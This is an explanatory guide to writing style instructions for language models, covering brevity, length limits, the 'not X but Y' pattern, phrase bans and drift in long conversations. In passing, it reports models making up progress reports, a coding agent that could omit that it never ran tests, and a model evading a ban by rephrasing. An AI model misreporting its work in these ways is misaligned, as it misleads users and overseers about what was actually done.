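> A cache keeps a copy of a page the server has already built. When the next visitor asks for the same page, the server sends the copy, which might take 5 milliseconds instead of 500. If every visitor sees a different page, though, the cache may not help.

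Each row below adds one thing to the instruction. The answers are illustrations written for this example, and a real model's answers would vary.

| Instruction | Illustrative answer |
|---|---|
| "Explain briefly and clearly why a database index speeds up a search." | An index stores sorted keys in a B-tree, so a lookup takes O(log n) steps instead of a full scan. |
| Add the reader: "The reader writes simple programs but has never studied databases." | An index is a sorted copy of one column, so the database can find a value without reading every row. |
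| Add the purpose: "They have a slow search and are deciding whether to add an index." | An index is a sorted copy of one column, so the database can find a value without reading every row. If your search matches most of the rows, an index may not help. Adding rows will also take slightly longer. |
| Add the sample: "Match the plainness and detail of this answer about a cache." | An index is a sorted copy of one column, with the row number beside each value. To find a match, the database looks at the middle of the list, rules out the half that can't contain it, and repeats. A million rows take about 20 looks, whereas without an index the database reads every row. If your search matches most of the rows, an index may not help. Adding rows will also take slightly longer, because the database has to update the index too. |
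| Add a length: "Use at most 60 words." | An index is a sorted copy of one column, with the row number beside each value. The database looks at the middle, rules out half the list and repeats, so a million rows take about 20 looks. If your search matches most of the rows, an index may not help, and adding rows will take slightly longer. |

The first answer is brief, as requested, but only because it uses jargon. Naming the reader removes the jargon, and stating the purpose adds two facts that bear on the decision. The sample adds a mechanism and a number. The word limit then cuts the answer from 84 words to 57, dropping a comparison and the reason adding rows takes longer. A limit of 30 words would probably remove one of the warnings as well, so it is safer to choose the length last, after seeing what a good answer needs to contain.

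Models also copy a sample's faults. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, base models imitated examples that ended in summaries, and their answers became much longer. A writer who doesn't want a closing summary should check that the sample doesn't have one.

To test the instruction, the writer can ask the model about 20 typical questions with and without it, collecting several answers to each because the answers will vary. Some questions should need only a date or a "yes" in reply. People from the intended audience can then answer comprehension questions about the explanations. The writer can cut any line of the instruction whose removal doesn't change the results.

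### Advice for current Claude models

The best instruction depends on the model's habits, so Anthropic publishes a separate guide for each model. For Fable 5, Anthropic says a short request for brevity works as well as a list of every unwanted pattern. It suggests telling the model to give the outcome first and to shorten answers by leaving out details that wouldn't change what the reader does next. It also suggests warning the model against saving space with fragments, abbreviations, arrows or jargon. The warning matters because a small model in Clark and colleagues' length-penalty experiment saved tokens by dropping grammatical words.

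In its guide for Fable 5, Anthropic also says that the model's reports after a long task can contain dense shorthand and refer to thinking the user never saw. Anthropic allows shorthand while the model works, but asks for complete sentences and no made-up labels in the final summary, adding, "If you have to choose between short and clear, choose clear." This advice fits the explanation that models coin labels during a task and carry them into the report, though Anthropic gives no figures for how often this happens.

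Anthropic tells developers to have Fable 5 check each claim in a progress report against the result of an action it took in that session. The model should report failed tests and skipped steps, and state verified results without hedging. Anthropic says this nearly eliminated made-up progress reports in its own tests, including on tasks designed to provoke them. The instruction is useful because it gives the model a way to check whether a hedge is needed, whereas "be less cautious" could remove honest doubt along with needless caveats.

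Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* explains that this model writes fewer updates during long tasks than Fable 5 did. Before asking for more, it advises developers to check for old instructions such as "hold all findings for the final response", which some wrote to quiet earlier models. If users still need more updates, the developer can ask the model for a line before the work starts, brief notes along the way and a recap that makes sense by itself.

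Fable 5.1 can also write long, dense prose. *Write better with Claude Fable 5.1*, a tutorial from DAIR.AI Academy, reproduces Anthropic's instruction against "mannered prose", which uses metaphor or flourish where a direct statement would do. One example replaces "a dial worth turning" with "a parameter worth varying". The tutorial argues that "be concise" is weaker because it doesn't identify which phrases to remove or what to put in their place. Anthropic also offers a one-line version that asks the model to remove all mannered prose. The tutorial doesn't compare the two versions on a set of answers, so it offers no evidence that the longer one works better.

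Opus 5.5 may need less correction. Anthropic says the model plainly reports what it did, what it found and what it needs from the user, and suggests starting with existing Opus 5 prompts. However, Anthropic warns in the guide to Fable 5 that detailed instructions written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can make the output worse. A developer who changes models should therefore test the new one without the old style rules before adding them.

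### Following a length limit

Length is the easiest part of an instruction to check, but models have often broken length limits. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, exceeded stated word limits almost half the time. They then added limits to existing preference pairs and marked an otherwise better answer as the worse one if it was too long. Models trained on these pairs broke the limits much less often.

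GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, so its failure rate is a poor guide to how often current models fail. A developer can measure a new model's rate by running a word counter over a few hundred answers. If a limit is strict, the product can count the words in each answer before showing it and have the model shorten any answer that is too long. Somebody should still read a sample of the shortened answers, because a model can meet the limit by deleting an answer's only useful hedge.

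### The "not X but Y" habit

Chatbots often write sentences like "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) calls this pattern epanorthosis, the Greek name for correcting what one has just said. The pattern shows how instructions compare with other fixes.

The pattern is useful when the reader probably believes the statement the writer rejects. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of the pattern in language-technology papers, notes that a useful contrast and an unnecessary one can use the same words. *Not X, but When* (2026) judges uses in Mandarin by whether they suit their context, because a count alone can't distinguish the two.

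Estimates of how much models overuse the pattern vary. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* cites Druck's finding that GPT-6 Astra used corrective phrases roughly 12 times as often as people did. That count covered a broad group of phrases, including "rather than" and "does not". Boggia counted a narrower set in English texts and found that three Claude models used them 2.2 times as often as people in speeches, but only a fifth as often in informal answers to questions. Both differences could be due to chance, because Boggia made seven comparisons without correcting for their number. Most of the human speeches were also old, including some by Lincoln and Jefferson.

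Boggia then tried to reduce the pattern in Italian speeches, advertising and essays:

| Method | Uses per 10,000 words before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A one-line instruction to write affirmatively and avoid the pattern | 42.9 | 15.0 |
| Generating six answers and keeping the one with the fewest uses | 59.9 | 20.9 |
| Asking for a second draft without the pattern | 59.9 | 0 |
| Preference training (DPO) on 570 pairs | 60.3 | 68.9 |
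| Demonstration fine-tuning on 797 plain examples | 75.4 | 1.7 |

The first row gives simple averages of Boggia's results for the three genres. The table doesn't rank the methods precisely, because the tests used different prompts and the instruction was tested on Claude, while the fine-tuning was done on a small open Qwen model. But it shows that an instruction can remove most uses of a habit at almost no cost. The reduction was statistically significant for speeches and essays but not for advertising.

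Boggia aimed to match the human rate, about 14 uses of the pattern per 10,000 words in Italian speeches and 12 in essays. With the instruction, the averages were near that rate, at 10.9 and 17.2, although no individual model came near it. The two larger Claude models stopped using the pattern altogether, and the smallest used it about half as often as before.

The human rates are doubtful. Two people checked a sample of the matches found by Boggia's Italian software and judged that 82% of those in model text were real examples of the figure, compared with 17% of those in human text. People mostly used the same words for ordinary contrasts. So the true human rate may be well below 12 or 14, although the software also missed some real cases.

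The fine-tuned version allowed finer control. Boggia trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can attach to a model and apply at partial strength. At three-quarters strength, the rate in essays fell from 51.3 to 12.3, close to Boggia's figure for human writing. In advertising, however, the rate rose from 68.5 to 96.0 at one-quarter strength, then fell at higher strengths. A developer would need to choose the strength separately for each genre.

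Boggia didn't measure whether the changed texts kept their meaning or whether readers preferred them. The paper also describes several methods without testing them, such as removing promotional writing from the training data, changing the preferences used in the main training, and lowering the probability of certain words as the model writes. *Antislop* (2025) lists text patterns that software can use to block "not x, but y". The patterns need long lists of exceptions, such as "minutes" and "years", which shows how hard even this habit is to define precisely.

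### Bans, descriptions and examples

Telling a model not to use a phrase can remove the phrase but not the habit behind it. Svihla (2026), in *Using Opus 5 Without Going Insane*, describes using Claude Opus 5 for several weeks of programming. The model kept ending its replies with an extra paragraph that began "One thing worth noting". When Svihla told it not to add caveats, it rephrased them. A longer instruction mostly worked. It listed the banned openings, told the model not to get around the list by rephrasing, and explained that the ban covered any postscript the user hadn't asked for.

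Banning one phrase does little because the model can use a similar one instead. Suppose, for example, that a model follows an answer with "One thing worth noting" 50% of the time, "Worth flagging" 20% and "Separately" 10%, and stops the other 20% of the time. If a ban removes the first phrase and nothing else changes, the remaining probabilities double, so the model writes "Worth flagging" 40% of the time, writes "Separately" 20% and stops 40%. An unwanted paragraph still follows 60% of answers, compared with 80% before the ban.

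Svihla also instructs the model to put any necessary caveat in a clause beside the statement it limits. Without that line, a ban on final caveats could lead a coding agent to omit that it never ran the tests. A positive description like this works best when the writer can say what the model should do instead. For example, "State any limit in the sentence it applies to" gives the model more guidance than "don't hedge".

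A ban best suits something exact that a program can check, such as an emoji or the word "delve". Examples are better for qualities that are hard to define, such as how much detail to give or how warm to sound. These recommendations rest mostly on experience. Boggia's one-line instruction and Svihla's longer one each combined a positive description with a ban, so neither account shows which part made the difference.

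Svihla estimates that the standing instructions get "maybe 70% of the way there", though the figure isn't based on a count. When an answer still isn't direct enough, he replies "simplify" until it is, usually two or three times. He says the shorter answer almost always has the same content, but in one of his examples the long reply identified three places where a program could find a login token and the short one mentioned only two. Svihla adds that the short answer was still wrong, but at least he could tell that it was.

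### Long conversations

Svihla also found that Opus 5 drifted back to long, confusing answers despite standing instructions. One likely reason is that the model's own replies become part of the text it continues. After 30 replies of 300 words each, a 100-word instruction makes up only about 1% of that text. If several replies were padded, they also act as examples of padding. OpenAI's order of authority gives a model's earlier messages no authority, but they can still influence which words come next.

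An instruction can also disappear. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may drop parts of a very long conversation, prioritizing the newest and most relevant information, and that the user may not know what is missing. Some products instead replace older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns developers using Fable 5.1 that these summaries can leave out constraints. A request for plain language in the first message could be lost either way, so developers should put lasting style rules in the system prompt and make sure any summary keeps them.

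These problems may be smaller in newer models. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 retains instructions well over long tasks, but gives no figures, and Svihla's account is one person's experience with a different model. To measure fading, a developer can ask the same question near the start of a conversation, after 10 exchanges and after 30, then compare the answers' length, hedges and unexplained terms. Repeating the test with a one-line reminder just before the question would show whether reminders help. The developer can also repeat the test with earlier replies that follow the instruction perfectly. If the answers get worse only when the earlier replies were bad, the model is probably imitating them.

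### Steering through internal activations

A developer with access to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, can change its style without an instruction. Boggia describes how this could work for the "not X but Y" habit. The developer would compare emphatic sentences with plain versions to find a direction in the activations that corresponds to the habit, then shift the activations away from it while the model writes, much as Fuentes and Mueller did with reading level. The size of the shift is easy to adjust, but the shift may also affect qualities the developer wants to keep. Boggia didn't test the method, and users of a commercial chatbot normally can't try it.

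### What instructions can't repair

An instruction may require a skill that the model lacks. When Rooein and colleagues asked early models to write for fifth-graders, most of the answers stayed far too difficult. The developer then needs a better model or more training, perhaps on examples labelled by intended reader. Similarly, "Hedge only when you might be wrong" helps only if the model can identify its doubtful claims, and many models state guesses confidently.

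Instructions about register also can't supply facts. Svihla found that Opus 5 sometimes guessed how software worked without reading the documentation, then built a confident explanation on the guess. Asking for plainer prose made such mistakes easier to notice but didn't correct them. He had to tell the model to read the documentation and give it the address.

Fixing one fault with an instruction can make another worse, as it can in training. Asking for fewer words may bring back jargon, and asking for confidence may remove a useful warning. Each time the instruction changes, its writer should therefore measure hedges, padding, unexplained terms and accuracy together.

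Most people never write a style instruction, so they get the model's default register unless the product they use has a system prompt that changes it. If thousands of operators have to add the same line to their system prompts, the developer should consider changing the training.
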